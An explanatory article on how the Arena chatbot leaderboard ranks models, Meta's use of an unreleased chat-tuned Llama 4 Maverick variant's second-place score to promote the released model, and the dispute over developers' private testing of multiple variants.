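# Chat-tuned leaderboard variants and the models actually released: Llama 4 Maverick, private testing on LMArena, and what a rank shows

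## How Arena ranks chatbots, and how the ranked model can differ from the released one

Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks AI chatbots by user votes. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena uses millions of these votes to estimate a rating for each model, then sorts the models by rating. Developers commonly cite the results when they present a new model. However, a rank applies to the model that users voted on, which may not be the model available to the public.

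In the best-known case, from April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Arena. People had voted for an unreleased chat-tuned variant, which Meta had adapted so that people would prefer its conversational answers. The released model ranked about 32nd.

The leaderboard has changed its name twice. Arena says it began as a doctoral research project at the University of California, Berkeley. LMSYS, the research collective behind the project, launched it as Chatbot Arena on 3 May 2023. The launch post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), ranked nine models using 4,700 votes. In September 2024 the leaderboard moved to its own website and became LMArena to gain more independence, according to LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). The founders announced a company in April 2025, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, and Arena announced its present name on 28 January 2026. By 22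 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard (2026) covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes.

### From a prompt to a vote

In each comparison, called a battle, Arena sends a user's request to two models and shows their answers side by side without names. The user can choose the better answer, call a tie, mark both as bad, or keep chatting until one model seems better. After the vote, Arena reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking.

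Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) set out Arena's method in *Chatbot Arena*. They chose paired comparison because a large crowd of strangers would not apply one marking scheme consistently, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they like more. Arena therefore gives voters no prompts or criteria. A keyword filter drops votes from conversations that mention a model or its maker, since a voter who knows the names is no longer voting blind. Since September 2025, another filter has removed votes from users whose voting looks arbitrary (Arena, *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026).

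In the data that Chiang and colleagues analysed, up to January 2024, a conversation averaged 1.3 turns and an answer 269 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so a typical vote compared two fairly short answers to a single request. In May 2026 Arena also began to count votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary one-model chats, where prompts tend to be longer and harder and more often concern code. Arena found that users in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if its own developer's model had written the earlier part of the chat. The rating calculation now estimates both effects and removes them.

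### From votes to an Arena score

At first the leaderboard used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight. In December 2023 it switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which fits all ratings at once to the whole record of votes. The post announcing the change, also titled LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), explained that a fixed version of a language model, unlike a chess player, does not improve or decline, so the order of its battles should make no difference. LMSYS also stopped pooling the votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, because a Bradley-Terry rating makes sense only if the model being rated does not change.

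The model gives every entry on the leaderboard one number, its Arena score. If A has score R_A and B has score R_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

The fitting procedure finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. Only the differences between scores matter, so a model at 1,500 has the same expected record against one at 1,450 as a model at 1,300 has against one at 1,250. The 400 in the formula sets the scale, so a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one.

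| Gap in Arena score | Odds for the higher-rated model | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1.06 to 1 | 51.4% |
| 50 points | 1.33 to 1 | 57.1% |
| 100 points | 1.78 to 1 | 64.0% |
| 400 points | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |

If A is rated 50 points above B, and B is rated 50 points above C, then A is 100 points above C. The rating model predicts that A will beat C in 64% of battles, even if the two have never been paired. Arena can therefore rank a new chatbot without pairing it against every other one.

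Entries near the top can be many ranks apart and still differ little in score. In a table that Arena published in November 2026, the first entry scored 1,526 and the fiftieth 1,471. By the formula, users would prefer the first to the fiftieth in about 58% of battles.

### Confidence intervals and rank spread

Each score is estimated from a limited number of votes, so different users and prompts would have produced a slightly different score. Arena shows this uncertainty as a confidence interval beside each score. The worked example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which made the ranking code public, uses the usual 95% level, meaning that about 95 in 100 intervals calculated this way contain the true value.

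More votes make the interval narrower. In the November 2026 table, an entry with 819 votes had an interval of plus or minus 21 points, one with 3,995 votes had plus or minus 10, and one with 43,925 votes had plus or minus 4. These intervals reflect only chance in the voting, so a model that only its developer can run can still have a very narrow one.

Ranks are less stable than scores because many models score within a few points of each other. In the same table, only six points separated 33rd place (1,476) from 51st (1,470). A six-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 50.9%, an advantage users would not notice.

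For this reason Arena now gives a rank in two forms. The raw rank is the score's position in the sorted list, and the rank spread is the range of positions that the confidence intervals allow. The best possible rank is one plus the number of entries whose intervals lie wholly above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other entries whose intervals reach above the bottom of the model's interval. In November 2026, for example, the entry in 24th place had a score of 1,485 plus or minus 10, so its interval ran from 1,475 to 1,495. Eight entries had intervals entirely above 1,495, so its best possible rank was ninth, and its worst was 50th. The entry just above it had the same rounded score but eleven times as many votes, and a narrower spread of 13 to 34.

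Older ranks need more care because Arena used to publish only each model's best possible rank. LMArena acknowledged when it changed the method that this favoured models with wide confidence intervals, and new models have the widest. The April 2025 ranks, including Maverick's, used the older method.

### One base model, many variants

Developers make a chat model in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer a question. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of requests with good answers, until it responds as an assistant would. In preference tuning, people (or another model in their place) compare pairs of answers, much as Arena voters do, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely.

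Pretraining is by far the most expensive stage, so a developer normally runs it once and tries many versions of the later ones. Changing the examples, the preference data or the stopping point (a saved state of the network is called a checkpoint) produces another variant. Variants of one base can have very different ratings, as the first Arena leaderboard showed. Meta's base model LLaMA-13B had a rating of 932. Alpaca, which Stanford researchers had made from LLaMA with instruction-following examples, had 1,008, and Vicuna, which LMSYS had made from LLaMA with conversations shared by users, had 1,169. The ratings were rough, but a gap of 237 points implies that voters would prefer Vicuna to LLaMA in about four battles out of five. The spread is smaller among models that have all had chat training. In December 2023, four chat models built on Mistral 7B had ratings between 1,045 and 1,083.

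Variants can also have the same weights and differ only in their settings. On the leaderboard of 22 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ranked seventh with 1,503 points when set to high reasoning effort, and a separate entry without that setting ranked thirteenth with 1,496. Arena has also listed a model separately by the service that runs it. In September 2025, the image generator Seedream 4 had one entry for an outside host and another for its developer's own service.

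A product name is therefore too general to identify what a score measures. The score applies to a leaderboard entry, meaning the exact model, settings and access point used to collect the votes. In December 2025, Arena renamed one entry from "grok-4-fast" to "grok-4-fast-chat" to make the variant clear.

### Private testing

Developers can also enter variants they have not released. Arena says it has helped developers test models, including unreleased ones, since March 2024. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena gives the variant an anonymous label and puts it into battles, where users vote on it as on any other model. Arena normally collects at least 1,000 votes, reports the score to the developer alone and then takes the variant down. The developer also receives conversation data from the test.

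A developer may test several variants of one model in this way. If it releases one of them, Arena can list that variant's score on the public leaderboard under the official name, marked as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. The other variants' scores stay private. Testing N variants and publishing only the highest score is called best-of-N selection.

Arena presents private testing as a way to give users a say in a choice developers already make internally, when they try many variations of a model before a release. The objection is that a model's public score may then be partly a result of this selection.

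### Three reasons why an entry can score above the released model

A leaderboard entry can rank above the model that people eventually use because of luck, a real difference between variants, or tuning for what voters like. Each cause requires a different check, so the arguments over Maverick and private testing depend on distinguishing them.

Luck affects scores because the number of votes is limited. If a developer tests five equally good variants with about 1,000 votes each, each score has an interval of roughly 20 points on either side, so the five scores will scatter and the highest will probably be above the true value. The published interval doesn't account for this, because it assumes that nobody picked the variant for its high score. The excess is called selection bias, and it shrinks as the same variant receives new votes. How many points it adds in practice is disputed.

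New votes do not remove a real difference between variants. When LMSYS separated the two GPT-4 versions in 2023, the March version had a rating of 1,201 and the June version 1,152. LMSYS considered whether Arena's users might have changed over the summer, or whether the March version might have benefited from not being compared with newer models. It put the March version back into battles, and its performance held up after 1,000 new votes. If a developer tests the stronger of two such variants and releases the weaker one, the score is accurate for the tested variant but not for the released one. To correct this, the released model itself has to be put into battles.

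Tuning for what voters like is harder to detect. A developer can train a variant to give longer answers, a warmer tone or more elaborate formatting, and win sincere votes. New voters will favour the same traits, so collecting more votes does not expose the tuning. If the developer releases the same variant, the ranked model also matches the released one. It remains unclear whether the preferred answers are also more correct or more useful. Arena's style control partly addresses this by statistically adjusting for the length and formatting of answers, but a fuller answer needs evidence beyond the votes, such as tests with known solutions.

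All three can contribute to a single gap. A developer might tune ten variants for conversation, publish the luckiest one's score and then release an eleventh. The difference between the two public scores would not show how much each step contributed.

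## The Llama 4 Maverick case

On Saturday 5 April 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and the larger Maverick, and previewed a third, Behemoth, which was still in training. Meta promoted Maverick partly by citing an unreleased variant's Arena score of 1,417, which ranked second.

### The announcement

Maverick is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters (the numbers a neural network learns in training) and run it on their own computers. It has 400 billion parameters but sends each token through a part of the network that uses only 17 billion of them. This design, called a mixture of experts, makes a model cheaper and faster to run, and low cost was central to Meta's case for Maverick.

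Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gave the Arena score in a list of takeaways near the top. Meta wrote that Maverick had the best ratio of performance to cost in its class, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". In the same item, it claimed that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a wide range of other tests. In the last item, it invited readers to download Maverick that day. Meta did not explain how the experimental version differed from the download. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, used the same wording about the experimental version in his launch announcement, which the independent AI researcher Simon Willison copied to his blog.

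Meta also noted, in a chart on its Llama website, that the version on Arena was "optimized for conversationality". TechCrunch first reported this, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). A reader could have inferred from the two notes that Arena's users had voted on a special version of Maverick, but not whether Meta planned to release that version or how the ordinary one would have scored.

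Visitors to the leaderboard had less information. The entry was labelled "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the label was correct, but that no note explained that the results did not apply to the freely available model. Visitors could easily have taken "Experimental" to mean an early copy of the model that Meta was about to publish.

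Beebom's *Meta Releases Llama 4 AI Models*, a launch report by a technology news site, credited the 1,417 points to Maverick itself. It placed the model just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above Grok 3, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and called this impressive for a model with only 17 billion active parameters. Readers could have concluded that they could download the second-best chatbot in the world and run it cheaply. Willison, a specialist, made the same mistake. He told The Verge that the second place had "really impressed" him and that he was kicking himself for not having read the small print.

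The performance-to-cost claim had a similar flaw. Meta took the performance figure from the experimental variant and the price from the released model, but the ratio helps a buyer only if both numbers describe the same product.

The Verge cited a report by The Information that Meta had repeatedly postponed Llama 4 because the model fell short of internal expectations. Those expectations had risen after the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that attracted wide attention. This background may help explain why Meta featured the score so prominently, but it is not evidence that Meta intended to mislead.

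### How outsiders noticed the difference

People noticed the discrepancy within two days because they could run the released model themselves. On 7 April, The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that several testers had found large differences between Maverick on Arena and Maverick on other services. The differences remained when the testers used Meta's recommended system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. A system prompt can considerably change the tone and length of answers, so if the testers had left it out, that alone might have explained the differences.

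Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, traced the cause to the sentence in Meta's launch post. In his post *Llama 4*, he concluded that the model on Arena was "just a different model", called the results fake, and criticised Meta for withholding the model behind the main result of its launch. "Fake" is too strong if it suggests that someone invented the votes, since nobody has shown that the battles weren't genuine. But Lambert is right that Meta used the score to promote a different model from the one that received it.

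Willison told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless" to him because he could not use the model that had received it.

### Arena's statement and the test of the released model

Arena responded on 7 April, according to The Verge; Willison (2025) reproduced the statement under the date of 8 April. Arena said it would publish more than 2,000 battles for public review and add the released version of Maverick to the leaderboard. It said Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also said it was updating its policies to prevent the same confusion from happening again.

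Arena's statement criticised Meta's disclosure but did not accuse the company of breaking a rule. The Verge and heise online both reported that the rules at the time did not explicitly forbid customised versions. Arena shared some responsibility for the inadequate disclosure, because it had displayed the score on its own site under a label that did not indicate the model was customised.

Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* reported that the published battles contained users' prompts, the models' answers and the votes. Outsiders could now read the winning answers, which were often long, heavily formatted and full of emoji. The released model had not yet taken part in the battles, so finding out how it would do required new votes.

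Arena therefore added Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct, the version that Meta had published on Hugging Face, a website where developers share model weights. In the name, "17B" stands for 17 billion active parameters and "128E" for 128 "experts", the specialised parts of the network among which it divides the tokens. "Instruct" means the model was instruction-tuned, so this was a fair comparison between two chat models.

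By 12 April the released model ranked 32nd, according to an update to The Decoder's article. It placed behind older competitors, including GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model*. Later that month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put it at 35th in *Mark Zuckerberg*, his interview with Meta's chief executive. A model can drop a few places like this when new models enter the list above it, even if its own score stays the same.

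The released model's score is less certain than its rank. The circulating figure of about 1,273 points comes from a software vendor's blog rather than Arena's own data.

| | Experimental variant | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Name on Arena | Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental | Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct |
| Available to download | No | Yes, from 5 April 2025 |
| Arena score, April 2025 | 1,417 | About 1,273 (unconfirmed) |
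| Rank, April 2025 | 2nd | 32nd |

The Decoder advised readers not to give Maverick's 32nd place too much weight. On the same list, the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and many models had nearly equal scores. The low rank therefore did not prove that Maverick was a poor model. Comparing the two variants is more informative, because it shows how much worse the downloadable model did on Arena than the advertised one.

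### What a gap of 144 points means

If the figure of 1,273 is right, the experimental variant scored 144 points more than the released model. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this difference into an expected result:

P(experimental beats released) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−144/400)) ≈ 0.70

The experimental variant should win about 70% of its battles against the released one, if each tie counts as half a win. If 30 of every 100 battles ended in a tie, for example, it would win about 55 and lose about 15. Users would notice a difference of that size after a handful of comparisons.

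The uncertainty about the released model's score hardly affects this conclusion. If its true score were 20 points higher or lower than 1,273, the expected share of wins would still be between 67% and 72%.

Chance in the voting cannot explain the gap either. A score from about 1,000 votes is uncertain by 20 points on either side. Even if both Maverick scores had been that uncertain, the difference between them would have been uncertain by about 28 points on either side, and the gap was five times that.

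The gap was also large for two chat models with the same name, about three times the gap between the two GPT-4 versions that LMSYS separated in 2023.

The two variants therefore differed in ways that voters cared about, but the scores alone don't show whether the experimental variant's answers were more accurate or merely more appealing.

### Meta's explanations

Meta first responded through a spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, in an email to The Verge. "We experiment with all types of custom variants," she wrote. She described the experimental model as a chat-optimised version that "also performs well on LMArena". She added that Meta had now released its open-source version and looked forward to seeing how developers would customise it.

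Gabriel confirmed that the two models were different and presented the practice as routine. That is credible, since researchers later reported that Meta had privately tested as many as 27 models on Arena in a single month before the launch. But he did not address the main complaint, which was that Meta had used an unreleased model's score to advertise the one it released. A company can test many variants without doing this.

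In late April, Patel asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the ranking. Zuckerberg said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could reach the top of Arena. He said the released version ranked lower because it had "no tuning for that at all". By his account, the high rank came from deliberate tuning, whereas Gabriel had described a chat model that happened to do well.

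Zuckerberg can only have meant "no tuning for that" to say that the released model had no tuning aimed at Arena in particular, because Meta had trained that model for conversation too. According to the launch post, Meta began with brief instruction tuning on the harder half of its examples. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the successful ones more likely, and finished with a light round of preference tuning. Meta wrote that this last step helped to balance intelligence with conversational ability, and it called the result an "industry-leading, general-purpose chat model". Neither Zuckerberg nor Gabriel described the extra training that the experimental variant had received.

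Zuckerberg also questioned Arena's value as a guide. He argued that such benchmarks often cover uses that differ from how ordinary people use Meta's products, and that optimising for them too much had "led us astray". He considered Claude 3.7 Sonnet a great model, for example, even though it was not near the top of Arena. This is a reasonable argument against building products around a leaderboard, but it is harder to reconcile with Meta's decision, about three weeks earlier, to put an Arena score in the opening summary of its launch post.

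Al-Dahle offered another explanation for the complaints about Llama 4. He wrote that Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready, and that he expected the services running them to need several days to get their systems working properly. Setup problems are common with new open-weight models because each service has to configure the software itself, and mistakes can make the answers worse.

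Faulty software might also have cost the released model some points, since Arena collected its first votes on that model during the days Al-Dahle was talking about. But it probably does not explain most of the gap. The released model was still around 35th when Patel spoke to Zuckerberg later in the month, and Zuckerberg attributed its rank to the lack of tuning without mentioning technical problems.

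### The separate allegation about test sets

The same week, according to The Verge, a separate rumour spread that Meta had trained its Llama 4 models to do better on benchmarks while hiding their real limitations. Al-Dahle denied that Meta had trained on test sets, writing, "That's simply not true and we would never do that."

A test set is the fixed list of questions in a conventional benchmark. A model trained on those questions and their answers may recall them without being able to solve similar problems, and its score will then exaggerate its ability. Arena has no such list, so training on test sets would not have been an obvious way to reach second place there. It also would not explain why two variants of the same model scored so differently.

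The two accusations also rest on different evidence. Meta confirmed that it had used a separate experimental variant on Arena, but this does not make the rumour about test sets true. Al-Dahle denied that rumour on Meta's behalf, and The Verge reported no evidence for it. His denial has no bearing on the use of the experimental variant.

In early independent tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, the released Maverick was competitive, but the results are not conclusive. The company combined seven standard tests into an index and gave Maverick 49 points, against 50 for GPT-4o and 53 for the latest version of DeepSeek V3. It raised Maverick's score to 50 and Scout's from 36 to 43 when it began to accept multiple-choice answers in a format that it had previously marked wrong. Some of the disappointing early results therefore came from the marking. However, when a test's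 questions are published, a model may have seen them in training.

Maverick did much worse on a test by Fiction.live, which asks questions about long stories. It answered 28.1% of questions correctly on texts of 120,000 tokens, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This cast doubt on Meta's claims about long documents, but it is not evidence of training on test sets either, since a model can be good at short questions and bad at long texts without having been trained on the answers. Comparing a model's results on published questions with its results on new ones of the same difficulty would provide better evidence.

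### LeCun's account

In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to start his own company, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results".

LeCun also said that Zuckerberg was "really upset", lost confidence in everyone involved, and then sidelined Meta's whole generative AI organisation. He said many people had left and others would follow. Zuckerberg had shown no sign of regret when he spoke publicly about the tuned variant to Patel.

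LeCun's statement matters because he was a senior figure at Meta and because he said "benchmarks", in the plural. Arena was the only benchmark for which Meta had disclosed using a special version. If LeCun meant that the team had also chosen other variants for other tests, the practice went further than Meta had acknowledged, and no single variant would have achieved all the reported results.

LeCun's account may be true, but there are reasons for caution. He did not lead the Llama 4 team or run the tests. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he had recently said that he had played almost no part in Meta's language models since the first Llama. He may have learned about the practice from colleagues or from the public controversy. He was also leaving on poor terms with parts of the company. In the same interview, he criticised its new AI leadership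 and called large language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence, while his new company was working on an alternative to them.

In the quotations, LeCun also did not name the benchmarks or the variants, or say who had made the decision. His words are consistent with both the Arena episode, which was public by then, and a wider practice that nobody has documented. They do not support the rumour about test sets, because using different models for different benchmarks means choosing which variant to report, whereas training on test sets gives a model the answers in advance.

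Meta reported that Maverick scored 80.5 on MMLU Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and 43.4 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Researchers with enough computing power can check these scores by running the released weights on both tests under the same conditions. If the released model scored well below the published numbers, that would suggest that Meta had used another variant for those tests too.

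### The experimental weights

The Arena score of 1,417 cannot be checked that way, because Meta does not appear to have released the experimental variant. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a survey of the models' technical documentation, lists only Scout and Maverick as open-weight releases. In August 2026, Meta's *Llama 4* download page still offered only those two. It gave benchmark results for both but no longer included an Arena score.

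On launch day, Meta invited people to try Llama 4 in its Meta AI assistant, which runs inside WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. Meta did not say in the announcement which variant the assistant used. It may have been the released model, the experimental one or a third version, so users' impressions of it cannot confirm or refute either score.

Outside researchers therefore have little to study beyond the 2,000 or so battles that Arena published. They cannot give the experimental variant new questions, test its accuracy on problems with known solutions or measure how it differs from the released weights.

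## The dispute over private testing

Meta had privately tested many Llama 4 variants in Arena battles before the launch, and other companies tested models this way too. Later in April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that a handful of developers had used private testing heavily, and argued that this gave them an unfair advantage. Arena's operators replied that the testing policy was public and open to everyone, and that the paper contained factual errors.

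The paper covers 243 models from 42 developers and draws on about two million battles. Eight of its 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research lab. Cohere develops language models and enters them on Arena.

### How the critics identified anonymous variants

Arena removes private tests from the battle data it publishes, so the researchers had to find the variants on the site. Between January and March 2025, they used a script to run 5,864 battles, about 150 a day. The script first prompted both anonymous models to say who they were, and often who had trained them. Then it sent an easy question that both would get right, such as the capital of England in one word, and voted for a tie. Finally, it saved the models' answers and the labels that Arena revealed, such as "kronus" or "goose".

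The researchers chose this procedure partly to avoid affecting the scores, since Arena's filter drops votes from such conversations and a tie would have had little effect even if it were counted.

Even a small daily sample is enough to find most variants. A variant that appears in 1 of every 100 battles has about a 78% chance of turning up at least once in 150 battles, and it normally stays on Arena for more than a day, which gives more chances to find it. When a labelled model consistently named the same developer, the authors attributed it to that developer. The model labelled "kronus", for example, named Meta in 73 replies. The authors also collected about 500 battles in March from Arena's vision leaderboard, where users ask about images.

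| Developer | Private variants, main leaderboard | Additional variants, vision leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 16 |
| Google | 10 | 0 |
| Amazon | 7 | 0 |
| Cohere | 4 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 |
| Nvidia | 2 | 0 |
| Alibaba, Reka, StepFun, xAI | 1 each | 0 |
| Academic labs | 0 | 0 |

The four Cohere variants on the main leaderboard were part of the authors' own experiments. Another 14 variants gave no indication of who had made them.

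A model's account of its own origin can be wrong. Arena's experimental routers, which pass each request on to another model, replied that they were ChatGPT or a Google model, and the authors assigned them to Arena only because they recognised the labels. A model that another company had built on Llama might also call itself Llama. The weakest attributions to Meta are those of seven variants labelled "unicorn-engine", which are based on 18 replies in total. Without those seven, Meta would still have 20 variants on the main leaderboard, each with at least eight replies. That is twice as many variants as Google had. Arena disputed several of the paper's figures but not this count.

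The paper acknowledges that its three-month study period coincided with the run-up to Llama 4, so it may have covered Meta's busiest period and undercounted private testing by developers with fewer launches. It describes the 27 variants as a count for March alone, but its own records show two of them in battles in February.

The audit counted the variants without access to their scores. Llama 4 also included models of several sizes, and the labels do not show which model each variant belonged to. The audit therefore shows that Meta had many variants to choose from, but not that Meta picked the best of 27 versions of Maverick.

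### The case against private testing

The critics first complain that not all developers knew what Arena allowed. By their account, Cohere entered an open-weight model called Aya Expanse in October 2024 and noticed that it appeared in surprisingly few battles. When Cohere asked Arena about this in November, it learned that some developers were privately testing several variants at once. Cohere had been entering models since March of that year and had never done so. The critics also found no private variants from academic labs, and concluded that Arena had told only certain developers about the option.

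Developers who did know could test several variants and keep the disappointing scores private, while a developer that entered a single model had to accept its score. The authors call withholding scores "retraction", although the unpublished scores had never appeared on the leaderboard. They argue that best-of-N selection can lift a weaker family of models above a stronger one, and support this with simulations and a small live experiment.

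"The Leaderboard Illusion" cites rapid changes at the top of the leaderboard as anecdotal evidence that private testing began before the period it audited. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model regained the lead the next day. The authors think a developer is unlikely to top the list twice in a week without testing several variants at once.

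The third advantage is access to data. A developer that hosts its own model can keep all the requests that reach it in battles. If another company hosts the model, the developer can ask Arena for only 20% of that model's battle data. Testing more variants also brings in more requests. When Cohere went from one private variant to three, its share of prompts collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimated each developer's share of LMArena's data from the number of battles its models took part in. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they had 62.8%, while the leading academic and non-profit labs had less than 1%.

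These requests are valuable partly because users repeat them. In Cohere's records, 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. A developer with many recent requests can prepare for some of the ones its next model will receive. "The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports that training on Arena data raised a model's results on a set of Arena questions.

Finally, the critics object to the way Arena retires models. Of the 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles, but Arena's software listed only 47 as retired. Arena collects no new data on a retired model, so the model's score reflects only the requests users made while it was active. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. If Arena retired a model with strong multilingual skills before this shift, the model's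 score probably understates how well it would do now.

### The critics' five recommendations

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to make five changes:

1. Publish the scores of all tested variants permanently, including private ones.
2. Set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time for each developer.
3. Retire models at the same rate whether they are proprietary, open-weight or fully open-source, for example the bottom 30% of each group.
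4. Choose battles in a way that reduces uncertainty in the rankings, rather than favouring large developers.
5. Publish a complete list of retired models.

For the fourth change, they proposed a rule from Arena's own research. It gives each possible pair of models a chance of selection in proportion to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about which is better:

P(pair) ∝ √(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

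Here n is the number of votes already collected for the pair, and v measures how variable the results are. The benefit of another vote falls quickly as n grows, so if two pairs have the same v, one with 10 votes is about 30 times as likely to be selected as one with 100. The rule does not depend on who made the models or how popular they are.

The first two recommendations address private testing most directly. A limit would give developers fewer chances, and full publication would show how the other variants did. The authors also asked developers to disclose how many variants they had tested before a launch, which even on its own would help readers judge how much selection might have affected a score.

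### Arena's defence

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena rejected the claim of favouritism. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many public and private variants as LMArena had capacity for. Large labs tested more variants, it said, because they developed more models.

Cohere was one of Arena's main examples. Arena said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, including vision models, since January 2025, two to three times as many as for labs such as OpenAI and xAI. That would be unlikely if Arena had reserved private testing for the largest companies.

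Arena also said it kept some scores private because its policy had always been to publish results only for publicly available models. Under such a policy, an unreleased variant's score stays off the leaderboard whether it is high or low.

Arena's broadest argument was that private testing serves the purpose of a benchmark by helping developers find their best models, which Arena called "a good thing". If users prefer one of five candidates and the developer releases that one, Arena reasoned, the public gets the model it chose, and the higher score fairly reflects a better choice. Arena also maintained that any gain from luck was small and would disappear as new votes came in.

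Developers have good reasons to want this feedback. They often finish training with several candidates that do well on different tests, and fixed tests may not show which one people will like using. On Arena, thousands of strangers can try the candidates on their own requests. The anonymous labels keep a company's plans confidential and prevent its reputation from influencing the votes. Singh and colleagues accept much of this, writing that there are valid reasons for private testing and that choosing between final candidates is very common.

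The two sides therefore disagree mainly about limits and disclosure. Publishing every score would make selection visible, but it could reveal unreleased products and discourage companies from testing candidates that might do badly. Companies might then choose between more of their candidates internally, without input from users. Disclosing only the number of variants would avoid most of these problems and still warn readers that a score might be partly due to selection.

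### Whether the policy was unstated

The policy on private testing was public a year before the paper appeared. LMSYS (2024) described the anonymous tests and defined a model as unreleased if its weights were not open and no public service offered it. Simon Willison copied this passage to his blog on 30 April 2024. Willison (2024) recorded that the offer was addressed to "open-source and commercial model providers", which supports Arena's claim that it was not meant for a few large companies.

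The policy was less clear about testing several variants of one model. It allowed providers to test "their unreleased models", which a developer could have taken to mean ten variants of the same chatbot or only one version each of several products. Yet it was specific about smaller matters, such as letting a developer ask to see a released model's rating one day before Arena published it.

In its reply to the critics, LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all developers could test multiple variants before release, effectively confirming that the existing policy did not. Its later policy includes that statement.

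The critics were therefore wrong if they meant that Arena had kept private testing secret. But they were right that Arena had not spelled out the point most important to their argument, which was that a developer might be comparing dozens of variants. Its competitors could have read the 2024 policy carefully without realising this.

Users knew even less. According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, Arena told the community when it added a released model for testing. It did not identify unreleased models, and once one of them appeared on the leaderboard, its score did not show how many others the developer had tested.

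### Whether developers had equal access

Formally, all developers had the same right to test privately. The critics do not report that Arena refused anyone's request, and Cohere could run private tests once it knew this was possible. The audit also found private variants from Reka and StepFun, which are much smaller than Google or Meta.

The figure of nine tests for Cohere comes from Arena's own records, which outsiders cannot check. It is compatible with the six variants in the audit, because the script captured only a sample of battles and stopped in March. More importantly, the tests came after Cohere had asked Arena about its practices, and some were experiments for the paper. They show that Cohere had access in 2025, but not that it or anyone else knew about the option earlier.

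Arena's comparison with OpenAI and xAI also left out the developers that tested the most variants. The audit found 43 variants from Meta across the two leaderboards, nearly five times Arena's figure for Cohere.

OpenAI and xAI were also large developers that tested variants privately, but the audit found only three from OpenAI and one from xAI. Company size and knowledge of the policy therefore cannot fully explain Meta's total. Meta may have chosen to test far more variants, as Arena's explanation suggests, so its higher total does not mean that Arena favoured it.

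The absence of academic labs is harder to interpret. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, had public models in battles at the time but no private ones that the audit could identify. Its researchers may not have known about private testing, may have had fewer candidates, or may have had no need to keep them confidential. The paper infers that they did not know, but it does not report asking them.

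Arena's rule lets everyone test "subject to our system's constraints," but it also doesn't specify who goes first when capacity is short. Arena could settle much of this by publishing the number of private tests for each developer and any requests it refused or delayed.

### Whether Arena listed only publicly available models

Arena said it had always published results only for publicly available models. Maverick's second-place ranking contradicts that statement unless Meta was offering the experimental variant through its own assistant, which Meta has never confirmed.

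The exception matters because Arena's argument about purpose depends on the same condition. Helping a developer find the variant people prefer benefits the public only if the developer releases that variant, which Meta did not do with Maverick. The critics had warned that nothing guaranteed the ranked version would match the public one. Arena's April 2026 policy requires developers to confirm in writing that the two are identical (Arena, 2026).

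### How much of the data open models received

Arena disputed the paper's claim that open models made up 8.8% of the leaderboard. It said this was a serious undercount and that its own statistics, published on 27 April 2025, gave 40.9%.

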